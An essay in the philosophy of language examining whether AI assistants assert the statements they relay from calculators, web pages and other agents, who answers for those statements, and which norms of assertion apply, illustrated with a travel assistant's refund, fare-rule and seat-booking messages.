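# Norms of Assertion for Statements That AI Systems Pass Along from Tools and Other Sources

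## What a relayed statement is and what it means to assert

To assert something is to claim that it is so, as when one person tells another the time of a train. Philosophers of language disagree about what the act consists in. A norm of assertion is a rule about what a speaker needs before making such a claim, which is knowledge on one view and good enough reasons on another. AI assistants that run on language models complicate both topics because much of what they state comes from elsewhere. A relayed statement is one whose content the system took from a tool, a document or another agent.

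Suppose a traveller who has cancelled one flight and moved another asks an AI travel assistant where things stand. The assistant answers, "Your refund is €412", "changes are free until 24 hours before departure" and "your new seat is booked". The refund figure comes from a calculator, the rule about changes from a web page, and the seat confirmation from a separate AI agent that handles bookings. The sentences look alike on the screen, and none of them shows where it came from.

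### From source to sentence

A language model works from a text called its context, which contains the traveller's question, the operator's instructions and whatever the model has written so far. To get outside information, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its input values. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context as more text, and the model then continues writing.

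In the last step of this procedure, the model writes a new sentence and doesn't have to copy the source's wording. The new sentence may keep, weaken or omit the attribution and any uncertainty stated in the source.

In the refund example, the assistant asks the calculator for 0.80 × 515, assuming that the fare was €515 and that 80% of it is refundable. The calculator returns only the number 412. The assistant supplies the words "your" and "refund" and the euro sign, as well as the premises about the fare and the percentage. If the refundable share is really 70%, the traveller will get €360.50, and the assistant's sentence is false even though the calculator made no mistake. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, begin with a similar gap between a number and what it is taken to mean. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network has put out the number 550, and she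 wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. In the refund example, part of the answer is easy to see, because the assistant's sentence turns the product into a claim about money owed.

Suppose the web page reads "On most fares, changes are free until 24 hours before departure". The assistant could pass on the full sentence and name the page. It could write "changes are free until 24 hours before departure, apparently", which hints that the claim is secondhand but omits the page and the restriction to most fares. The answer the traveller actually got includes neither a source nor any sign of doubt, and a traveller on one of the other fares who relies on it will be charged for a change.

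In the seat example, the booking agent may itself be relaying a message from the airline's reservation system. If that system returned "request received" and the booking agent wrote "seat booked", the assistant's statement matches the message it got but is wrong about the seat.

### What the speaker answers for

A flat statement gives p without a source or a sign of doubt. An attributed statement has the form "source S says that p" and claims only that S says so. For example, someone who says flatly that flight changes are free until 24 hours before departure is mistaken if the airline charges for them. If they instead say "according to the airline's fare page, changes are free until 24 hours before departure", they are mistaken only if the page contains no such rule, whatever the airline charges. Direct quotation also makes the speaker responsible for the wording, so a speaker who puts quotation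 marks around a paraphrase has misquoted, even if the sense is right.

English speakers can report a statement without endorsing it. "According to the fare page, changes are free, but I wouldn't count on it" makes sense. With "given" in place of "according to", the second half sounds wrong, because "given the fare page, changes are free" already endorses the page's claim. *On the co-optation of according to as an evidential in English* describes "according to" as probably among the most frequent markers of reported information in written English, and notes that a speaker may use it without endorsing what it introduces. Cuzco Quechua, a language of southern Peru, has a grammatical marker for reported information. A speaker who adds it to a declarative sentence need not commit to the reported content, and Faller (2019) concludes that such utterances are not assertions.

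An attributed statement can convey much more than it asserts, and speakers can use attribution to distance themselves from a point they raise. When Martin Bashir interviewed Diana, Princess of Wales, he put some of his most delicate points to her as things that newspapers had suggested. Course material from the Open University describes the result as distance, because the interviewer raises the point but the press remains its author. Similarly, a traveller who asks "Can I change for free?" and is told what is on the fare page will probably take it as a yes. That yes is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts implicature with assertion, which people generally think of as open, explicit and direct.

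The form of a sentence doesn't settle whether the speaker is asserting it or reporting it, either. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) observes that a person who has to report exactly what someone said can reply "Shut the window", and the listener will understand those words as someone else's. Similarly, if the traveller had asked what the fare page says about changes, "changes are free until 24 hours before departure" would have been understood as a report of the page. But the traveller asked about the actual terms, so the sentence wasn't just a report.

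### What turns a sentence into an assertion

A speaker who says "If changes are free, you can wait until Friday" does not claim that changes are free. The same content can appear in a question, a wish or a supposition. The logician Gottlob Frege used the term "assertoric force" for what distinguishes an assertion from these uses, and theories of assertion are attempts to explain that force.

Accounts of assertion fall roughly into four families. Some define it by its norms, as the speech act subject to a particular rule about what one may say. Others define it by its effects, as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* discuss several versions. A third group defines it by its causes, as the outward sign of an inner state, which for Frege was a judgement that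 the content is true. On the commitment view, which goes back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth.

Assertion can be defined as the speech act of presenting something as true and answering for it, as opposed to quoting, guessing or acting a part. Neither element is enough by itself. A guess also presents something as true, in a sense, and a speaker can answer for a claim without quite making it. Peter Pagin gives the example of a speaker who announces "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed". Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, therefore requires both elements. On his account, a speaker asserts p by uttering an expression with the content p, thereby presenting p as true and taking on a commitment to p.

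The commitment makes the speaker accountable, which means that other people may blame her if p turns out false. It also makes her responsible for defending p. If somebody asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?", she has to give adequate support or take the statement back. Someone who said "I guess the refund is €412" can simply answer "I don't know, I was guessing". If she had said "Your refund is €412", that answer would be an admission that she lacked the support her statement required.

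Marsili counts deferring to the person whose testimony one relied on as a legitimate way to meet a challenge. So a speaker who relays p as a flat assertion, and names the source only when asked "How do you know?", is fulfilling a duty that the assertion created. If the speaker names the source in the sentence itself ("the fare page says..."), they have not vouched for p at all.

Relying on a bad source may excuse a false statement, but the statement is still an assertion. Marsili gives the example of a medieval speaker who says that the Sun revolves around the Earth. He had good reasons and nobody should blame him, but he still asserted it. A statement can also be an assertion when the speaker can't be caught. A prank caller on an isolated public phone can be sure that nobody will ever trace a lie to him, but what matters is that people would be entitled to blame him if they did. It is much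 harder to say whether blaming a piece of software could ever be appropriate.

### Who answers for it

Everyday talk of "the speaker" doesn't distinguish producing a sentence from answering for it. Goffman separates three roles. The animator, whom he calls "the talking machine", voices the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to what they say. Usually one person fills all three roles, but a clerk who reads out a deposition only animates it. A politician may be the principal of a speech that a speechwriter authored and an interpreter is voicing in another language.

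*Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the scheme to a story in which a woman, Ann, repeats a remark by her husband, Don. Ann animates the remark, Don is its author, and in telling the story Ann holds him accountable for it. She also takes her own stance towards what he did in saying it, so she is not a neutral channel.

The travel assistant is the animator of all its sentences, if text on a screen counts as voicing. Authorship varies from one to the next. The assistant composed "Your refund is €412" around a number. If it lifted the rule about changes word for word, then whoever wrote the fare page is the author of that sentence, and the booking agent may have supplied the wording about the seat. (Goffman's author also selects the sentiments, and people who doubt that a language model has any to select will want a thinner notion of authorship here.)

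The principal is the hardest role to assign. "Your refund is €412" reads like the position of whoever owes the money, presumably the airline, but the airline may never have seen the figure. The rule about changes is the airline's position if it comes from the airline's own page, but only a blogger's account of that position if it comes from a travel blog, and a sentence that states the rule without its source doesn't show which. Perhaps the company that runs the assistant is the principal in every case and makes a proxy assertion, which is an assertion through the words of another. The assistant might also be its own principal, if such a system can have a position or answer for one, or there might be no principal at all.

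### The form of a norm

Suppose that somebody does answer for the sentence. Most of the recent literature on what the sentence then needs starts from a schema by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, which Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, quotes:

> One must: assert p only if p has C.

In the knowledge norm, C is "the speaker knows that p", and in the reasonableness norm it is "it is reasonable for the speaker to believe that p". *Norms of Speech Acts* points out that C can also concern the audience. One proposal requires that the assertion be fit to give a hearer knowledge.

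Williamson holds that the norm is constitutive, which means that it makes an act the kind of act it is. The rules of chess, for example, make pushing a carved piece of wood diagonally across a board a bishop's move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson thinks that an act's relation to the norm makes it an assertion in the same way. A player who nudges a bishop to a better square while his opponent looks away breaks the rules of chess but is still playing chess. Similarly, Reinikainen notes in *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion* that a liar who knows that p is false may still assert p.

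In John Searle's older usage, a "constitutive" rule is instead a definition, which nobody can break. A player who leaves the enemy king an escape square has broken no rule by doing so; he has just failed to give checkmate. Marsili argues that, because of these two usages, much of the debate mixes up two rules. One is a definition, which says that a speaker asserts p if and only if, in saying p, the speaker comes under the obligation that p must have C. The other is the obligation itself, which people violate every day. *Norms of Speech Acts* objects that Williamson does not accept Searle's distinction. That is a fair defence of Williamson, but the two rules are still worth distinguishing, whichever usage of "constitutive" one adopts.

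If an assistant relays that a seat is booked without knowing that it is, it may still have made an assertion, though one that breaks the norm of assertion. Williamson also holds that performing a speech act takes some sensitivity to the difference between following its norm and breaking it. This gives a sceptic a better argument that the assistant has asserted nothing, since one can reasonably doubt that a given assistant has any such sensitivity.

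The definition of assertion and the obligation it carries constrain each other. Philosophers who favour different norms also tend to count different utterances as assertions, a problem *Norms of Speech Acts* discusses at length. Williamson's knowledge norm goes with a narrow class of assertions that excludes predictions and conjectures, while Matthew Weiner, who requires only truth, includes predictions. Whether relayed statements look like assertions therefore depends partly on the norm a theorist chooses, and an argument about AI systems that doesn't state its norm is hard to assess.

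Two questions about the travel assistant remain. When "Your refund is €412" appears on the screen, is that an assertion that places an obligation on the assistant, the airline or the company that runs the assistant? If so, what must be true of the calculation, the fare page and the booking agent's message before the assistant may state the amount without naming its source?

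## The view that a relaying system asserts nothing

Some philosophers think that "Your refund is €412" only looks like an assertion when a machine produces it. They disagree about what the machine lacks, which could be belief and intention, something to lose, concern for the listener, or moral responsibility. If they are right that it asserts nothing, it can't break a norm of assertion. A wrong refund figure would be a malfunction, like a clock running slow, or the fault of some person or company.

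### Belief and intention

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a machine as making assertions and then took the description back. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, quote his reason, that the concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". An airline clerk who sees 412 on her screen can pass the figure on, name a lower one to save her employer money, or keep quiet, so she chooses whether to tell the truth. An AI assistant has the number in its context and a procedure for producing the next word. If it has no beliefs, it can't decide whether to say what it believes.

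A speaker can assert p without believing it, since liars assert things they disbelieve. Williams and Bayne think the plausible requirement is that a speaker must at least be able to believe or disbelieve what she says.

Gubelmann, and separately van Woudenberg and colleagues, object that machines have no intentions. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would have asserted nothing, because they weren't trying to say anything. Paul Grice's classic account of communication requires much more than trying to say something. The speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

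Such intentions are hard to find behind a relayed statement. The developers presumably want travellers to believe what the assistant tells them, but none of them had the figure €412 in mind. Whoever wrote the fare page intended readers to believe that changes are free on most fares. The assistant dropped the restriction, so nobody intended anyone to believe the resulting statement.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have no literal meaning without certain intentions behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the question of whether a model's outputs are assertions doesn't arise. But the no-assertion view doesn't require so strong a claim, since a person testing a microphone can utter a meaningful sentence without asserting it.

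One reply looks for the missing choice in the machine's behavior. Billy Wheeler proposes that a machine can testify if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) doubts that chatbots such as ChatGPT can do this, but the doubt is empirical and concerns the systems of the time. A system that reports a stored figure to some users and withholds it from others would come close to meeting Bernard Williams's test, unless one insists that storing a figure isn't believing it and that following one branch of a program isn't deciding.

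The dispute is partly about words. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that language models assert, but he thinks these conceptual arguments establish only a point about terminology. An opponent can call the machine's output "quasi-assertion" and maintain that people learn from it just as they learn from assertions. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller support this with an example in which an airport employee announces a gate change over the loudspeaker, and the next day a computer makes the same announcement. The message has the same function, passengers experience it the same way, and (according to Freiman and Miller) the explanation of how they come to know the gate is the same, so it is unclear why only the first should count as an assertion.

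The example works against the view that passengers learn the gate through the announcer's beliefs, since an employee reading from a sheet may not be thinking about the gate at all. It is less effective if asserting something also means answering for it. When the gate turns out to be wrong, a passenger can ask the employee what she based the announcement on, and she can explain or apologise. The similarity of the two announcements also leaves open whether the employee was asserting anything herself or the airport was asserting something through her.

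### Something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They base the second requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

An output has a descriptive function if it is there to tell people how things are, as a thermometer's reading is there to show the temperature. A language model that has only been trained to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, because its outputs are there to be probable continuations. If someone asked such a model about the refund, €250 might be as good a continuation as €412, since both look like refunds. Developers usually train the model further, and some of this training rewards correctness or "groundedness", which means keeping to what the sources contain. Butlin and Viebahn accept that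 outputs may acquire a descriptive function in this way.

Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for sanctioning: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition, since users can and do notice how often a given chatbot is right. They think some chatbots may also meet the second, because developers use human ratings to shape how a model answers, but that even advanced chatbots fail the third.

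They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, because people track its accuracy and it responds to their tracking. Yet it would be strange to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that the people pressing the button are punishing it.

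Training for groundedness works much like the button. If a rater marks the assistant down for leaving out "on most fares", the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that it is less likely to leave out such restrictions. This makes the outputs more accurate and also changes what they are for, which is why it can help with the first requirement. But a low mark isn't bad for the model unless the model has interests that the mark sets back. A human travel agent who gets the same complaint may lose customers and her employer's good opinion. More training of the same kind would make the assistant more accurate, like a better thermometer, but wouldn't give it anything to lose.

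Even the first requirement is less straightforward for relayed statements than it appears, because a statement can be grounded in its source without being correct. For example, a seat confirmation based on a mere "request received" is grounded but false. If a model's training rewarded only agreement with its sources, its outputs arguably serve to describe those sources, and they describe the traveller's seat only as long as the sources do.

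Butlin and Viebahn require only that an asserter be capable of being sanctioned. Marsili's untraceable prank caller, who seems to assert with nothing to lose, meets this condition because he has a reputation and interests like anybody else, even if he has arranged for them not to be at stake. The linguist Schlangen (2025) states the general idea in a keynote: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The consequences he has in mind range from mild annoyance to loss of freedom.

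It is harder to say what counts as an interest, and Butlin and Viebahn give no full account. They suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious, or else care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. The second condition might be fairly easy to meet. For example, a booking agent might keep working around obstacles until it gets the seat, and its operator might cut off its access to the reservation system after too many false reports. Losing credibility would then interfere with what the agent is pursuing, whereas the thermometer isn't pursuing anything. Whether the agent meets the second condition depends on whether this kind of pursuit amounts to caring, which we can't determine from its sentences.

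Williams and Bayne have a different complaint. They take the objections to chatbot assertion seriously, but they fault Butlin and Viebahn, among others, for not explaining why chatbots seem to assert. A thermometer can't defend a reading when someone challenges it, or withdraw it when someone shows it to be wrong, and a chatbot can often do a passable version of both. (Their own proposal is an intermediate category, proto-assertion.)

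### Respect for the listener

Almotahari's argument is meant to work against quasi-assertion too. It runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect".
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So present-day language models can't speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
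5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation when working out what to say, and to act on that. A traveller who asks "Can I change for free?" wants to know about her own ticket, so a clerk with discursive respect checks which fare she bought before answering. Almotahari takes the idea of cooperation from Grice, who held that people in a conversation generally fit their contributions to its accepted purpose.

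The argument is valid, but its second premise is the most open to dispute. Almotahari defends it indirectly. He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives discursive respect ought to return it, or else they are free-riding. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them, and we don't. If you walk away from a person mid-sentence, you owe them an explanation or an apology, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still writing. He suggests that this is because a model can't be harmed by disrespect in the way people can, such as by being made to feel small.

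The tab example is convincing about what users owe the model but much less convincing about what the model lacks, because users could owe it nothing for another reason. If a thing has no welfare, nothing we do can be unfair to it, however useful it is. Almotahari allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child without the child owing any in return, and he explains this exception by the adult's role as a caretaker. A helpful machine without welfare might be another exception.

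He answers that the obligation to reciprocate is essential to discursive respect, so anything that failed to create the obligation wouldn't be close enough to count. But the traveller's knowledge that her ticket allows free changes depends on the clerk having checked the fare, and doesn't seem to depend on her owing the clerk some courtesy for it. Someone who doubts that knowledge depends on the speaker's moral standing has no reason to accept this defence of premise 2.

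Almotahari also points out that language models routinely produce falsehoods, and he quotes researchers who attribute this to a training objective that doesn't depend on whether the text is correct. This argument has some force when a model answers from memory, but less when an assistant has been further trained to keep to its tool results. Butlin and Viebahn are willing to grant a descriptive function in the latter case.

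He uses Premise 5 against the loudspeaker example. The employee is cooperating with the passengers who learn the gate from the announcement, he says, and a language model isn't, so the passengers' knowledge has a different explanation in each case. He adds the proviso that the employee isn't just performing a mindless task like a robot. But many airport announcements are close to that, and so is a lot of other human relaying, such as a receptionist reading out appointment times. Either these people assert nothing, or assertion requires rather little respect.

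Almotahari can reply that premises 4 and 5 describe how assertion works when everything goes as it should. He grants that people may often learn from speakers who are reliable but uncooperative. He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, and accepts that small children assert things in the everyday sense. This protects the argument but narrows its conclusion, because "Your new seat is booked" could still be an assertion in the everyday sense, which is the sense relevant to the traveller's complaint if there is no seat.

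### The testimony gap

The last argument starts from a claim that most writers on AI ethics accept, that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) combine this with Robert Brandom's view that to assert a claim is to take responsibility for justifying it to others. They argue that machines can't take on this responsibility and so can't assert or testify. They conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine.

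Sparrow's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible involves remorse, punishment and the expressive bodies that machines lack. He and Flenady admit that this explanation is contentious, but their argument would work with any other reason for denying that machines are full moral agents.

"Worthless" sounds too strong, and Brandom's own example shows why. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, so a listener who knows about the parrot can infer that something red is nearby. Brandom treats the parrot as at most a measuring instrument. It applies no concept, so it isn't committed to anything that follows from the thing's being red, such as that it isn't green. When a person says "That is red", the listener can use what was said as a premise, but the parrot gives the listener only the fact that it squawked. Both are evidence, and Sparrow and Flenady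 agree that a person who has watched a machine track something over time can form beliefs from its outputs. But that person is then responsible for those beliefs.

The machine can't answer a challenge to a claim. A speaker who names the person who told her refers the challenger to someone who can answer, but "The machine said so" doesn't. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell to argue that this reply may excuse the person who relied on the machine but doesn't justify the claim.

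For the travel assistant, the gap in responsibility is wider for some sentences than for others. If the traveller doubts "The airline's fare page says that changes are free", she can ask the airline, which published the rule and can answer for it. For "Your refund is €412", the calculator's maker will presumably vouch for the multiplication, but nobody has vouched for the 80%. The gap is wider still for the statement about the seat, because a challenge would pass from the assistant to the booking agent to the reservation system before it reached anyone capable of taking responsibility.

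Sparrow and Flenady support their view partly by noting that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop when a light turned red. They take the ability to act on one's words to be part of grasping them. This point is weaker now, because an assistant that can rebook a flight or issue a refund does act on some of what it writes. Such an assistant is more like a human speaker in this respect, though that doesn't make it responsible.

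People rely on machines all the time without noticing any gap. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of an online retailer whose website lists a product as out of stock. He believes it, acts on it and would repeat it if asked. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that someone has usually vouched for the machine already, and here that would be the retailer. But they think vouching leaves the gap only "plastered over", because the community that accepts a voucher's word can later withdraw its acceptance, much as judges revise earlier decisions. Vouching can also lead to injustice, when other people hold someone answerable for outputs that she never endorsed and had no means of checking.

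### Readings and make-believe

Travellers learn from the assistant's sentences, so if these are not assertions, they must be something else, perhaps instrument readings. Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has a non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is, such as a record of good results or other people's word.

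Iizuka discusses two difficulties in applying Sosa's account to chatbots. The first is Freiman and Miller's objection that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so none would count as reliable. Iizuka answers that people interpret what they read. Someone who glances at a clock showing 1:55:06 believes that it is about five to two, not exactly 1:55:06. He concludes that an instrument needs to be stable but doesn't need to be right. Anyone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can use it to tell the time, but a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. The second difficulty, which Freiman raised, is that Sosa's account covers dials and displays but not outputs that are already sentences, whose content one can simply believe.

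Iizuka's solution is to classify beliefs by what the recipient does. A recipient who takes a sentence at face value treats its source as a testifier, while one who corrects for the source's known quirks treats it as an instrument, whether the source is a machine or a person. Iizuka reports that ChatGPT often mistranslated the philosophical term "reliabilism" into Japanese, but in ways that a user could learn to recognise and correct.

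He also works out what happens when users take outputs at face value but filter them. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a belief formed in this way is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, this comes to about 0.93, so a good filter can make up for a poor source. With b = 0.5, the filter is no better than a coin flip, and the result falls to 0.6. A flat relayed statement moves the traveller towards the second case, because it removes the source and the hedges that she could have used to filter.

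The other candidate comes from Mallory (2023), who accepts in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but denies that their users are confused. Mallory treats the outputs as props in a game of make-believe. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger in a play regardless of why it was grown, and a string of text can likewise serve as somebody's statement even though nobody made it. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to his therapy program ELIZA, and he thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she may have been playing along, as theatregoers do when they fear for a character.

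People can learn facts through such games. When they say that the Italian town of Crotone lies on the arch of the boot, they use the pretence that Italy is a boot to convey where the town is. On this view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but still conveys when the film is on. Mallory extends this to pocket calculators, whose users ask them questions and read the marks on the display as answers.

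The idea of an instrument reading seems sufficient for the calculator's 412. The device is stable, and a convention for reading its display plays the role that Mallory gives to pretence. People can read 26 degrees off a thermometer without imagining that it is speaking. But this account covers only the number. The rest of the sentence, and the 80% behind it, are only as reliable as the assistant that supplied them.

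The summary of the fare page is harder to treat as a reading. If the assistant always left out restrictions, a traveller could learn to add them back, as with the fast clock. But Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update. An assistant may therefore keep "on most fares" in one answer and drop it in another, and a traveller who sees only one answer can't tell whether a restriction is missing. The title of Mallory (2025), *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, fits this problem, since "stochastic" means partly random.

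Make-believe better describes how people read such a summary, as if someone who had looked at the page were telling them about it. If the assistant copies the sentence word for word, no pretence is needed, because the traveller is reading what the airline wrote. But fictionalism doesn't help her decide whether to believe a paraphrase. Mallory leaves that question to a separate study of how particular systems work, and Magnus criticizes him for this. Fictionalism also doesn't account for her complaint if she believes the summary and the airline charges her for the change. A prop can't wrong anyone, so if she has been wronged, it was by whoever offered her the assistant as a way to find out the rules.

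## The view that the system speaks on someone else's behalf

Whoever offered the traveller the assistant may have used it to tell her that changes are free, which is more than handing her a faulty prop. The statement would then be a proxy assertion, with that party as the principal. It would matter less that the assistant may have no beliefs and nothing to lose, because the principal would be responsible for the statement.

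### Spokespeople, scripts and errands

In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of having tapped his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, repeated a prepared statement that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Obama made this denial through Lewis. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* takes the example from a news report. The reporter passed the same statement on to her readers, but she wasn't denying anything on Obama's behalf, because repeating someone's words, even accurately, isn't the same as speaking for him.

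Ludwig explains the difference in terms of authorisation. The principal has to designate the spokesperson, and the audience has to understand how spokespeople work and know that this person is one. He compares the role to that of a rook in chess, which almost any small object can fill, but only if both players treat it as a rook.

Proxies can do things other than assert. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, mentions a landlord who sells his property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. In one of Ludwig's examples, a homeowner who is abroad gives someone power of attorney, and that person's signature completes the sale of the house rather than describing a sale that has already happened.

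Lewis had a script, but many spokespeople have only general instructions and answer questions in their own words. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines someone with less freedom than that. A father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa has to be able to talk to a shopkeeper and adapt to what is on the shelf, but she doesn't need to be a competent speaker in general. If somebody asks why she bought whole wheat flour, that question is for Bart to answer.

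### Machines in the proxy's place

Nickel discusses programs that turn data into sentences, such as route planners, and divides the work of speaking between the program and its owner. The program supplies the content and form of a statement. A person or company can supply the statement's force, and then bears ultimate responsibility for it. Google Maps can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered, so Nickel treats the program as their author. But he thinks it would be absurd to hold the program accountable for them.

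A program needs some sophistication to be an author in this sense. For example, it must usually respond to evidence, and it must be possible for its statements to show a kind of insincerity, which Nickel locates in the program's design. A coffee retailer might pay the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. A thermometer isn't an author, because its designer can predict the reading from the temperature alone.

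Nickel also excludes machine summarisers. He calls them media because they pass on existing messages and draw no conclusions beyond their source texts. The summarisers he had in mind selected whole sentences and reworked them to fit together. An assistant that drops "on most fares" from the rule about changes produces a stronger claim than its source contains, so by Nickel's own standard it is no longer just a medium.

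Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, explain how a principal can be committed to a statement it has never seen. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, before any official writes to them. The official who sends the letter puts that commitment into words. She needs authority to do so and has to stay within the state's commitments, but according to Green and Michel she doesn't need the elaborate intentions that Grice's account of communication requires.

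Green and Michel's machine example is a police department that vouches in advance for its system's notices. The department deploys robots called RobotCops along a German motorway to measure speeds, consult weather forecasts and accident records, question drivers, and choose between a warning and a fine of up to €20. When a RobotCop tells a driver that he was speeding, it asserts this on the department's behalf. Green and Michel doubt that a simpler system, which only sends automatic letters to speeding drivers, asserts anything, because it doesn't represent the world in a way that would give it objectives. They claim only that someone could build a RobotCop, not that anyone has.

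Arora (2024) requires a proxy to be able to do much less. Williams and Bayne report that, on Arora's account, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions. But a proxy assertion always needs a principal, and a relayed statement may have several possible principals or none.

### Finding the principal

Suppose the airline runs the travel assistant on its own website, under its own name. Customers know the airline put it there to answer their questions, so the arrangement comes close to satisfying Ludwig's conditions. "Your refund is €412" is then the airline's statement of what it owes, just as if a clerk had written it.

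The airline seems to be speaking through the assistant even if the amount is wrong, but Green and Michel's account makes it hard to explain why. If the airline's terms promise 70% of the fare, it was committed to paying €360.50, not the €412 the assistant stated. If a proxy has to stay within the principal's existing commitments, nobody may be speaking when the assistant gets the amount wrong, which is when the traveller most needs somebody to complain to. Green and Michel probably don't mean the requirement so strictly, since they say that a tax official who manipulates the figures has lied on behalf of the state. It makes more sense to ask whether the principal authorised statements on the topic. The airline authorised the assistant to tell customers about their refunds, so by this test it was speaking even though the amount was wrong.

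Now suppose an independent travel company runs the assistant. The company can assert that the airline owes the traveller €412, but this doesn't make it the airline's assertion, just as you don't admit a debt when your neighbour tells people about it. The developer of the language model is a less plausible candidate for the party the assistant speaks for. Green and Michel describe artificial speakers as proxies for their human creators, but the people who trained the model have no position on this traveller's refund. The calculator's maker is also an implausible candidate, because it hasn't authorised anyone to speak for it about refunds.

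An assistant that writes "changes are free until 24 hours before departure" isn't speaking for whoever wrote the web page, because publishing a page doesn't appoint everyone who repeats it as a spokesperson. If the independent company's assistant had written "The airline's fare page says that changes are free on most fares", it would have been reporting someone else's claim, like the reporter who passed on Obama's denial. Without the attribution, it isn't reporting the claim either. A travel blogger who has never heard of the assistant can't have designated it as a spokesperson, and may have written that changes are free only "on most fares". The unqualified statement therefore belongs either to the company that runs the assistant or to nobody.

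If the airline runs the assistant, it has told the traveller two different things, one on its fare page and one in the chat.

The statement about the seat has the longest chain behind it. If the airline lets the booking agent's operator sell seats on its behalf, the agent's "seat booked" could work like a signature under a power of attorney and help make it true that the traveller has a seat. If the operator may only forward requests, "seat booked" is just a claim about what happened in the airline's reservation system. The operator may have to answer for that claim to the company that runs the assistant. But the traveller doesn't know that the operator exists, so on Ludwig's account it can hardly be speaking to her through a spokesperson. The assistant's company could be, provided that it offers to confirm bookings and not just to look them up.

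All of this assumes that somebody deployed the assistant for a purpose. If the traveller asks a general-purpose chatbot the same questions, Williams and Bayne think there is usually no clear candidate for the principal. They cite Freiman's observation that algorithms generate a chatbot's answers without direct human involvement, unlike a recorded "Please mind the gap" or Siri reading out a text message from your brother. Green and Michel's account avoids this problem only where an organisation has given the system's outputs its blanket endorsement.

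The lack of direct involvement can't be the whole difficulty, since Bart isn't involved in choosing the brand of flour either. The difficulty is also that no one has committed to standing behind what the chatbot says about airline refunds, and users don't understand anyone to have done so. A chatbot's provider could make that commitment, perhaps for some topics and not others. Until it does, the proxy view implies that nobody has asserted anything, which is the conclusion it was supposed to avoid. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that defenders may see the limited scope of their accounts as a merit. For relayed statements it is one, because two assistants can show the traveller the same sentence when a company stands behind only one of the assistants.

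### Conduits and latitude

Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, but they raise a dilemma, which Williams and Bayne take up, about what the systems themselves are doing. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit and asserts nothing herself. A proxy with more freedom to interpret the person she speaks for makes an assertion about what that person believes, and she can lose credibility if she has no grounds for it. So a chatbot that is a conduit asserts nothing, while one with more freedom needs the understanding, the attitudes and the stake in its own credibility that critics say it lacks.

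A defender could accept that the assistant is a conduit, because the traveller has still received an assertion from the airline. Williams and Bayne object that this underplays the ways advanced chatbots seem to be more than conduits. That may be true, but the traveller can find out who told her about the refund without an explanation of why the assistant seemed like a speaker.

A bigger problem is that the assistant isn't a conduit. Unlike a script reader, it composes part of the message itself.

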